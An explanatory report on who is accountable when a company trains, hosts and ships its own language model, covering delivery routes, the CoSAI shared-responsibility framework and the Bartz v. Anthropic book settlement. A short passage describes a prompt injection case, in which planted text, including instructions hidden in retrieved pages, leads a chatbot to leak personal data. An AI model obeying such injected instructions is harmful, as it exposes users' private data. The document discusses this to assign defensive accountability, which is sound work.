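# Accountability of a frontier model provider that trains, hosts and ships its own language model

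## What a model provider does and what customers can see

A model provider is a company that trains a language model and makes it available to others. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should come next. People use language models to answer questions, write software and handle customer service. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all model providers, and the most capable current models are called frontier models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Most businesses that want such a model therefore use one trained by someone else.

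Several providers also run their models and sell access to them. A customer then depends on one company to choose the training data, train the model, test its safety, keep it secure and generate each answer. Who is accountable for each of those steps, and how would a customer know whether the company had done them properly?

### From training data to an answer

Developers start by collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Careful curation can also reduce copyright and privacy violations and leave a record of where the material came from. People usually cannot tell from a model's answers which books or websites it was trained on.

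The provider then pre-trains the model. This first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These learned strengths are numbers called weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has the file can run it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, at different points in training and release. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes a checkpoint as a snapshot of the trained model. A company can accumulate many checkpoints, and it has to keep track of which one it tested and which one it sold.

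Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, developers refine it by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is correct. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A provider may also test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards (shorter versions are called model cards). A system card is worth having, but good results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". The company that writes the specification often also runs the tests and decides whether the model has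 passed.

The provider then stores the finished weights and copies them to the machines that will run the model. Engineers can check that a copy matches the original by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. A digital signature, which is a cryptographic mark, also shows who approved the file.

Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer, and the company that does this is the host. Suppose a travel agency builds a booking assistant on a provider's model. The agency is then a downstream company, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. When a traveller types a question, the agency's software puts a system prompt before it, which contains the agency's standing instructions (keep to travel, quote prices in euros). The software sends the whole text through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests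 to a hosted model. At the host, a router directs the request to a machine that has the weights loaded, safety classifiers screen the text, and sampling software picks each next piece of the answer from the probabilities that the model computes. The traveller is therefore using a system in which the model is one component. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

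The agency will want its assistant to behave tomorrow as it does today, so it asks for a pinned version, which is a fixed, dated release of a model that a customer can keep calling until the provider withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID in the API stands for one fixed snapshot, even though newer IDs no longer include a date, and that Anthropic ships any update under a new ID. However, the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same, and Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

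Customers can use a pinned model version only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. Users then have to migrate, and researchers lose the model for comparative studies. While it is available, a pinned version gives customers part of the inference-time integrity they want, meaning assurance that the stated model, unaltered and running correctly, answers the request.

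### Three delivery routes

The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples of how a model reaches the market, which include an API, a cloud computing service, a public repository and a copy on the customer's own infrastructure. To establish who can check what, it is enough to distinguish between the provider's own app or API, a cloud company's platform, and weights that anyone can download.

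When customers use a provider's own app or API, the provider holds the weights and runs the model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how hosts might swap one model for another, customers receive text and sometimes limited metadata, such as the probability the model assigned to each piece of its answer. They cannot inspect the weights or the system that serves them. They can send the same test questions every week and compare the answers, which may reveal that something changed but not what. Professional auditors typically see only the same fixed interface as users, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), and must check after the fact, without control over prompts, sampling or internal logs. App users see even less than API customers, because the provider writes the app's system prompt and may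 choose which of several models responds.

The cloud route is more tangled. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to the model alongside its other computing services, and the name on the bill does not settle who runs the model. Take Anthropic's Claude models on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which offers them in two forms:

- On Amazon Bedrock, AWS is the host. The provider delivers the model, and AWS copies the software into accounts that its own staff operate. AWS's *Data protection* is explicit that model providers have no access to those accounts, and so none to the logs or to customers' prompts and answers.
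- On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers log in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* sets out.

On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the operator also varies by model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models there, with no connection to the services OpenAI operates. Claude can also run on Azure, but Anthropic then operates the inference, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

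An arrangement like Bedrock puts a second company between the provider and the customer, and that company has its own reasons to care about which model it received and how well the model runs. But it receives a finished model, so it has little insight into the training data. The arrangement also limits what the provider can see. For two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, apart from a temporary exemption for some customers, and AWS may have people review what its classifiers flag. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share the retained material with model providers. If Claude misbehaved on Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably have to hear of it from AWS or a customer. Customers can see little more than before, because they can log their own API calls but the weights stay in AWS's accounts.

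Anyone who downloads a model's weights, usually called open weights when they are available this way, can run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models as those released with their complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read every probability it computes. A customer can keep such a copy indefinitely, compute its hash and rerun last year's tests on it. But the label does not imply that the developer has published its training data, training code or filtering procedures, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes.

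*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Downloading therefore lets customers examine the most but leaves the provider least able to fix problems. A customer that pays another company to run the downloaded model still sees only the text that an interface returns.

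### Accountable and responsible

Project managers distinguish between "responsible" and "accountable", which people often use interchangeably. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. If a family hires a builder to renovate a kitchen and the builder brings in an electrician, the electrician is responsible for the wiring. The builder is accountable for it, so if the lights fail, the family calls the builder, who cannot simply refer them to the electrician.

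*Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, allows only one accountable person for each task and describes that role with the phrase "The buck stops here." The *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026), from New Mexico State University, is more flexible about sharing the work among several people but also advises a single accountable role. The reason for the rule is that if two people answer for a task, each can blame the other. The accountable party for an activity is therefore the one party that must answer for it, as distinct from those who carry it out.

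Business customers know a related division of responsibility from cloud computing. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides the hardware among customers. A customer that rents a virtual machine must install security patches on its operating system and configure its firewall, while AWS patches the infrastructure underneath. The division depends on the service. For a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer looks after its data, encryption options and access permissions. Customers can use compliance documents that AWS supplies to verify AWS's share of the work.

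That scheme has two parties and is about protecting computers and data. It has no obvious place for the people who chose a model's training data or judged the model fit for release, and customers cannot make up for those people's mistakes by installing a patch. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is one attempt to fill this gap. It extends the scheme and assigns exactly one accountable party to each activity.

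A provider that trains, hosts and ships its own model has five duties that matter most to its customers:

1. **Training-data governance.** The provider should know where its training data came from, have the right to use it and keep records that prove both.
2. **Testing before release.** It should find out what the model can do and how it fails before others depend on it, and report the results truthfully.
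3. **Protection of stored weights.** It should keep outsiders and unauthorised staff away from the files, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the provider's controls.
4. **Signed model files.** It should sign the files it releases, so that a recipient can confirm who approved them and that nobody has altered them since.
5. **Serving the model it promised.** It should answer each request with the model that the customer asked for, unaltered and running correctly.

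### One company at every handover

The people who gather the data for a model pass it to those who train the model, who pass a checkpoint to the testers, and the approved weights go into storage and then to the servers. When different companies carry out these stages, each handover is a delivery under contract, and the recipient has its own reasons to check what it receives. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, compares the model provider to a carmaker, the AI platform to a dealer and the customer to a driver, and expects the dealer to make sure that the cars it sells are in good order. When one company trains, hosts and ships the model, it is both carmaker and dealer, so there is no separate dealer to check the model. Customers cannot inspect the model either, because they buy the use of it and do not receive a copy.

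Customers benefit when one company trains, hosts and ships a model. With several suppliers, a failure tends to lead to blame-shifting. CoSAI (2026) describes the model provider blaming the configuration, the cloud company blaming its customer and the application team blaming the model's limits. With a single provider, a travel agency whose assistant starts inventing flights has one company to call. That company can learn more about the failure than anyone else could, because it can compare the training records, test results and server logs, whereas for a model on Bedrock, AWS has the logs and the provider has the training records. It can also fix the fault by retraining the model, correcting the router, changing a filter or withdrawing the model.

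A company that trains, hosts and ships its own model also holds most of the evidence about its conduct. If testers find a problem a week before launch, they report it to colleagues of the people who set the launch date. If a router sends requests to the wrong machine, the provider's logs may show it, while the customer sees some odd answers and has to guess the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, though it acknowledges that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect their trade secrets. The customer therefore knows which company is responsible but has very little evidence with which to hold it to account. It can take the provider's word or ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement from an auditor or a machine that a step took place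 or that a fact holds. An attestation from the provider's own staff adds little to the provider's word, and an outside auditor can vouch only for what the provider lets it examine.

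## The CoSAI framework: one accountable party for each activity

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* gives companies a method for naming who is accountable for each part of an AI system. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. People from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta reviewed the text, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee, so some of the companies the framework is meant for helped shape it. It does not bind them, because CoSAI issued it as guidance, not as a formal standard.

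Its central principle is short: "There should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." To apply it, CoSAI cuts an AI system into five layers:

1. **Business and usage:** an organisation's policies on AI, its decisions about risk and the rules of its industry.
2. **Information:** the data that goes into and comes out of the system, including whatever employees paste into chatbots that nobody approved.
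3. **Application:** the product that someone builds on the model, with its guardrails and its connections to other software.
4. **Platform:** the computers and software that run the model and offer it to customers.
5. **Model provider:** the training and supply of the model itself.

Older schemes of this kind have three layers. According to CoSAI's own comparison, they do not address training-data governance, which CoSAI's fifth layer is meant to cover.

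### A leak with four accountable parties

CoSAI's worked example is a prompt injection attack, in which someone feeds a model text that it mistakes for instructions. The attack gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a database that it can query. Picture the travel agency's booking assistant reading out other travellers' passport numbers. CoSAI divides the failure like this:

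- The model provider is accountable for how easily the base model falls for injected instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card.
- The platform provider is accountable for keeping one customer's processes apart from another's, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
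- The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

One leak can have four accountable parties without breaking the rule, because each answers for something different. CoSAI wants the people discussing the leak to ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one, rather than whose fault it was.

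If the agency built the assistant itself on the provider's own API, there are only two parties. The agency is both developer and deployer, and the provider supplies the model and runs the platform. The agency can examine its own part in an afternoon by reading its access rules and checking whether the assistant should ever have reached the passport numbers. The provider's part is harder to examine, because although the agency can try the same attack on other models, it depends on what the provider chose to put in the model card to learn about known weaknesses.

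In an appendix, CoSAI lists the kinds of text that can enter a model and who is responsible for each. The customer is always responsible for the user's question, and the model provider is always responsible for the model's built-in safety instructions. Responsibility for the system prompt falls to the customer on a managed platform, but to the app's developer in a finished app. For documents that the system looks up while answering, CoSAI lists responsibility on managed platforms as "Shared". It is awkward to leave this open, because an attacker who cannot type into the chatbot can hide instructions in a web page or file that it later retrieves.

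### Training a model and serving it

CoSAI lists the duties of model providers in its appendix on the model supply chain. Providers must check where their training data came from and whether they have a licence for it, test for bias, protect private information during training, and track each dataset from its raw form to the finished model. They must have testers attack the model, document its abilities and limits, and secure the training infrastructure. They must also track versions, publish model cards, disclose vulnerabilities and use cryptographic signatures to protect the model's integrity. CoSAI gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM as examples of model providers.

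Each entry is about a line long. The entry on signatures does not specify who should sign, when, or how a customer would check the signature. Secure storage of the finished weights has no entry of its own.

CoSAI creates a separate role, "AI Model Serving", for whoever operates the software that answers requests. That party must control access to the API, validate inputs, monitor outputs and ensure the model's integrity both when it loads and while it runs. The model provider is responsible for training, tuning and storing the model, and the platform provider is responsible for managing the physical computers. The duty to serve the promised model therefore falls on the host, so a company that hosts its own model has this duty because it hosts the model, not because it trained it.

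CoSAI says the integrity checks are meant to keep "malicious or compromised artifacts" from running. That is narrower than a customer might like, because a host could answer with a smaller model without telling the customer and arguably still pass, as long as that model was genuine and untampered.

The AI Model Serving role is also missing from CoSAI's detailed matrices. They have columns for the model provider, the cloud or platform provider, the agentic provider (which supplies software for running autonomous agents), the application developer and the end user's organisation. None has a column for AI Model Serving or a row for ensuring that the right model answers. CoSAI places the role in the platform layer, so a reader can only guess that the platform provider's column covers it.

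### The same company on each delivery route

The simplest case is the provider's own app. CoSAI classes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as software as a service, and makes the provider accountable for the technical implementation across every layer. The customer manages its own usage policies and data. CoSAI acknowledges that this convenience has drawbacks, including limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

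With an API, the customer takes over the application layer, and the host depends on which offering the customer bought. Google Cloud, like AWS, offers both a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, which Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* advertises, and one that Google operates, which Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* documents. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* cover the other two clouds:

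| How the customer gets the model | Who serves it | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app or Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS's (workspaces from before 18 September 2026 may run elsewhere) |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google's |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google's |
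| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's |
| Downloaded open weights | The customer, or a host it hires | The customer's choice |

In the first four rows, one company is both model provider and host. In the next two, the cloud company serves the model and takes over some other decisions too. For example, Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it operates. These can differ from Anthropic's, so a customer that needs a pinned version until next spring has to ask Google.

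The division of responsibility can also change for the same product. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers in June 2026 could use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they instructed AWS to retain their data and share it with the model provider. By November, AWS was storing and reviewing that traffic itself and no longer sharing it. A business still using its accountability chart from June might then have listed the wrong company for part of the abuse monitoring.

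A customer who downloads the weights becomes the host and takes on responsibility for load-time and runtime integrity. The company that trained the model remains responsible for everything in the supply-chain appendix. This is the natural reading, though CoSAI's tables are hard to reconcile with it.

### Where CoSAI's tables break the rule

Each of the seventeen rows in CoSAI's most detailed matrices has exactly one accountable party, in keeping with the framework's principle. The rows cover activities from staff training to computing infrastructure.

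CoSAI's summary matrix is inconsistent about who is accountable. For each layer, it has one row for the customer and one for the provider, and each row covers four ways of buying AI. Eleven of the customer's twenty cells read "Shared", but all twenty of the provider's read "Provider-managed", even where the customer rents bare computers and runs everything on them itself. For that arrangement, CoSAI marks the model layer "Customer-owned" in the customer's row and "Provider-managed" in the provider's. These labels are incompatible under CoSAI's own legend, which defines "Customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls, and "Provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer.

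A note on the risks of customer-run infrastructure goes further and gives the customer "Full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". That is reasonable if a bank trained its own model, but it cannot be right if the bank downloaded Meta's Llama, which CoSAI uses as an example, because Meta chose the training data and the bank may never find out what was in it.

CoSAI also breaks its rule of one accountable party elsewhere. It names two accountable parties for three of the five layers in its table of evidence, and it describes "shared accountability" between the agentic provider and the application developer for the most autonomous agents. When CoSAI does name a single party, it sometimes names the wrong one. It makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples, even though the application developer does the work.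 If the travel agency fine-tuned a model on out-of-date brochures and it began recommending hotels that had closed, the model provider would be accountable.

The best defence of the rule is that a layer contains several activities, so two parties can share a layer without sharing any single activity. AWS and its customers, for example, both patch software, but never the same software. CoSAI's legend supports this reading by defining "Shared" as each party having its own complementary obligations. So does the *Layer Integration Matrix*, a tool based on an earlier draft of the framework, which Bill Stout, one of the framework's lead authors, publishes online. In the tool, one "primary" party is accountable for each concern, and a "shared" party carries out or supports the work. On this view, a layer marked "Shared" should be divided until each activity has one accountable party.

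Suppose a business uses Claude on Bedrock and the answers suddenly get worse. "Serving Claude" can be split into separate activities, each with one accountable party. Anthropic must deliver the right files, and AWS must load them unaltered and send each request to a properly configured machine. But the software that AWS copies into its accounts may include code that Anthropic wrote, running where Anthropic cannot see the logs. A fault can also affect more than one company's service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing error that degraded Claude in 2025 also reached Bedrock, where it affected at most 0.18% of requests to one model.

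Splitting the activity again, so that Anthropic answers for writing the software and AWS for running it, works only if someone foresees the fault and draws the split in enough detail to cover it. A failure that falls between two activities has no accountable party, which is the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. Customers would do better to define the activity by the result they are paying for, which is that the stated model, running correctly, answers each request. They can then hold the host to that result and let the host pursue its supplier, just as a client can hold a builder responsible for faulty wiring and let the builder pursue the electrician.

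When one company trains and serves the model, the division of responsibilities does not matter to the customer, because the same company holds all of them. The rule still applies inside the company, though customers do not normally see how responsibility is assigned there. CoSAI intends the rule to settle responsibility "internally and externally", and a provider needs to know whether its head of training or its head of infrastructure is accountable for a checkpoint that was stored on the wrong server.

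### One practitioner's mapping of Anthropic

Robert Chuvala's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (June 2026) applies the framework to businesses that use Claude. Chuvala runs a small security firm, deploys Claude daily and sells consulting on the subject. Neither Anthropic nor CoSAI has endorsed the mapping.

Chuvala holds Anthropic accountable for the model layer however customers access Claude, and lists secure model storage, signed model artifacts and inference-time integrity among that layer's standard controls. The host is accountable for the platform layer: Anthropic for its own API, AWS for Bedrock, and Google for the version of Claude it runs. A Bedrock customer should therefore get evidence about the platform from AWS, and work through AWS to meet its obligations on data location and incident response.

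Most of this follows from the framework, but the assignment of inference-time integrity does not. CoSAI makes the party that serves the model accountable for runtime integrity, and on Bedrock that party is AWS. It would be strange to hold Anthropic accountable for what happens on machines its staff cannot access. On Anthropic's own API the disagreement has no practical effect, because Anthropic both provides and serves the model.

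Chuvala also makes two smaller errors: classing Bedrock as rented infrastructure, when CoSAI lists it as a managed platform, and presenting "'Shared' is not a valid final answer" as part of the rule, when that sentence isn't in CoSAI's text and CoSAI's tables don't follow it. But Chuvala is the clearest advocate of splitting activities "at the right granularity". If a business runs its app on Cloudflare and calls Anthropic's API, the app's uptime and the model's availability are separate activities with different vendors.

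Chuvala advises customers to ask Anthropic for the model card of the exact version they use, its current safety policy, an auditor's report on its security controls, recent summaries of red-team and capability tests, and its policy on announcing changes in the model's behaviour. The last request is a good one because a customer that has tested its product against a model needs to know when that model changes. Chuvala would put the duty to give notice in the contract. However, nothing on the list would let a customer check a signature or confirm which model answered.

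### The evidence a customer can ask for

CoSAI has the same blind spot. It wants evidence for every assignment of responsibility and lists the minimum that a customer should require from each type of vendor. From a model provider, that means model cards, training-data documentation, bias evaluations, red-team results and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of software components. Set against the provider's five duties, the list thins out quickly:

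| Duty | Party that CoSAI makes accountable | Evidence on the model provider's list |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data governance | Model provider | Training-data documentation, bias evaluations |
| Testing before release | Model provider | Model cards, red-team results |
| Protection of stored weights | Model provider, by implication | None |
| Signed model files | Model provider | None |
| Serving the promised model | The host, under "AI Model Serving" | None |

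CoSAI offers the list as an example and refers readers to a companion workbook for detailed requirements. In a separate table, it asks for SLSA attestations, which are signed records of how software was built. These nearly cover signatures, but they do not cover storage or serving.

A customer whose model provider also hosts the model can use CoSAI's list for platform providers as well. That list adds a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over a period of months. Depending on its scope, the report might cover how the company protects its model weights. Nothing on either list would show which model answered a given request.

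The lists also differ in that CoSAI expects platform providers to supply an outside auditor's report, whereas a model provider can write every item on its own list. Wickey Wang's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, published in Security Boulevard the same month as the framework, argues that naming the responsible party is not enough without proof. Wang wants model companies to produce an equivalent of the SOC 2 report for how they develop and deploy models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* already call for an independent assessment at least once a year. CoSAI (2026) lists a standing group on the framework in a summary of its second year, so a later version may require more.

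When an accountable party fails, CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and repair to regulation and contracts, and it advises organisations to write remedies into their agreements with suppliers. The framework's layers may matter little to an injured customer, as one of its examples shows. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay $812.02. Whether Air Canada could recover any of that from a supplier would depend on their contract.

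## Training data: the Anthropic book settlement and the disclosure laws

CoSAI expects model providers to give customers training-data documentation but devotes only about a line to it. Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit over pirated books, gives a better idea of what the documentation would have to cover, because the judge had to work out where Anthropic's data came from, what its engineers did with it and what records existed.

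### How Anthropic got its books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge William Alsup accepted the writers' version of the facts about the pirated copies, as judges must at that stage of a case.

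In early 2021, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew came from pirated copies. That June, he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

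Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to some major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. He began buying print books in bulk, often second-hand, and Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of them. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

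Anthropic put both pirated and purchased books into a central library that it meant to keep forever. Engineers chose subsets of the library for "data mixes", the blends of text used to train particular models, and compared the results. They copied each chosen book into a training set, removed page numbers and repeated headers, and converted the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model processes. Training then copied the tokens repeatedly. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies.

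### What the June 2025 ruling decided

US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the work. Anthropic argued that it had made all its copies for one purpose, which was training. Alsup disagreed and judged three activities separately:

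- **Training models on books was fair use.** Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads the classics, remembers them and then writes something new.
- **Scanning purchased books was fair use.** Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and nothing suggested that Anthropic had passed the files to anyone else.
- **Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use.** All four factors counted against Anthropic, which had taken for nothing what it could have bought.

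The authors had also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright law does not protect authors from competition.

The ruling on training is narrow. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that it "would be a different case" if infringing text had reached users. He also declined to rule on library copies that engineers had made for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them. Because the parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, other judges are free to disagree with it.

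### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library. US law lets a copyright owner claim a fixed sum per work, commonly $750 but as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The maximum for the 482,460 works the settlement covered would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before fees and costs.

The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. The library often held several copies of the same book, and a book qualifies only if it has a standard identifying number and its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors whose publishers never registered their books get nothing but keep their right to sue.

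Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that law firms left out of the fee award then appealed, as did a class member who objected to the terms.

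Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the first payments nevertheless reached authors in the week of 23 November. They were $2,203.56 per work, around 70% of each award. The author usually splits the award with the publisher if the publishing contract is still in force. Entangled Text (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* that the stock-market flotation has brought forward Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million, which is now due within 30 days of the offering's closing.

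The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also required Anthropic to delete everything it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with "any copies that originate from the torrented copies", within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic could keep the books it had scanned and had to keep anything that another legal duty required it to preserve. It certifies the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers, so its customers receive no evidence of it.

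### What the settlement left open about the models

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. Some authors asked for deletion, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that the settlement could not provide it. One could argue that the weights are themselves copies of the pirated files, since Alsup had assumed, for the purposes of his ruling, that trained models hold compressed copies of the books. The agreement does not address that argument.

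Anthropic's only statement about its models in the agreement is that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any large language model it had released commercially. The *Order on Fair Use* found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of both collections, which is consistent with the statement if those models were never released. The statement does not cover Books3, because the settlement is limited to LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic is bound by what it signed, and a false statement could be costly, but no independent auditor has verified the statement.

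The settlement ended claims over Anthropic's past conduct, up to 25 August 2025, involving the listed books, but it gave Anthropic no licence to train on them in future. If Claude now reproduces a long passage from one of these novels for a customer, the novelist can still sue. According to Writer Beware, about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have also filed their own lawsuits. A company that builds on Claude therefore has one judge's view that training is lawful and Anthropic's own statement about two pirate libraries. The company's contract determines whether its supplier would pay if a rights holder sued.

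### Tracing a book into a model

A provider needs dataset lineage to identify which books it used to train which model. Dataset lineage is a record that tracks each dataset from its source, through cleaning and selection, to every model trained on it. Bartz v. Anthropic shows why this record matters and how hard it can be for outsiders to see it.

Anthropic had at least part of such a record, a spreadsheet showing what was in the data mixes for various models. It gave the spreadsheet to the authors' lawyers and then withdrew it in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. Anthropic was asking the court to excuse the piracy because training needed the books, while resisting evidence about which books it had used, and Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company.

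The destruction clause also depends on lineage, because a company can delete every copy descended from the original download only if it knows where those copies went. The *Order on Fair Use* notes that hundreds of engineers could open the library and make copies for other uses, and that no internal controls limited what they did. A provider that logs each copy as engineers make it can still trace the copies years later, while one that reconstructs the trail after a lawsuit will probably miss some.

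### What the law makes providers publish

Europe and California now require providers to publish some of this information without waiting for a lawsuit.

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models, which include the large language models in this account. Besides preparing technical documents for regulators and downstream companies, these providers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they have to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued an official template for the summary in July 2025, with three main headings:

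1. **General information.** The provider identifies itself and the model, lists the types of data (such as text, images or audio) and gives the approximate amount of each in broad ranges.
2. **List of data sources.** The subheadings are publicly available datasets, private datasets obtained from third parties, data crawled and scraped from online sources, user data, synthetic data (text or images that AI models generated), and other sources.
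3. **Data processing aspects.** The provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and what it did to remove illegal content.

The entry on scraping is probably the most revealing. Providers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped from each, with a lighter rule for small companies. A newspaper can check the list for its own domain, but the template does not call for individual works, so a novelist cannot look up a book. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish.

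California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes from a court ruling. The topics include:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what kind;
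- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 covers ownership more directly than the EU template, because it requires a developer to address whether its data includes copyrighted work and whether it paid for the data. The EU template is more useful for finding out which websites a provider relied on.

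Neither law would necessarily have exposed Anthropic's pirate library. Both cover the data used to train models that a company offers to the public, and Anthropic maintains that it did not train its commercial models on the LibGen and PiLiMi books. A provider could therefore publish an accurate summary of the training data for every model it sells while keeping millions of pirated files for research. Alsup faulted how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, regardless of what it later trained on them.

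### Two providers' descriptions, side by side

Providers were describing their training data in system cards before either law applied. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, each cover the subject in a short passage:

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Publicly available information, no end date | Publicly available information up to March 2025 |
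| Other companies' data | Information accessed through partnerships | Non-public data from third parties |
| Users' data | Information that users provide | Data from users who opted in |
| Paid or in-house work | Material from human trainers and researchers | Material from labelling services, contractors and Anthropic itself |
| Rules for web crawling | Not described | Crawler follows websites' instructions and avoids pages behind a login |
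| Filtering | Reduces personal information; screens out harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors | Removes duplicates and classifies data |
| Names and sizes of datasets | Not given | Not given |

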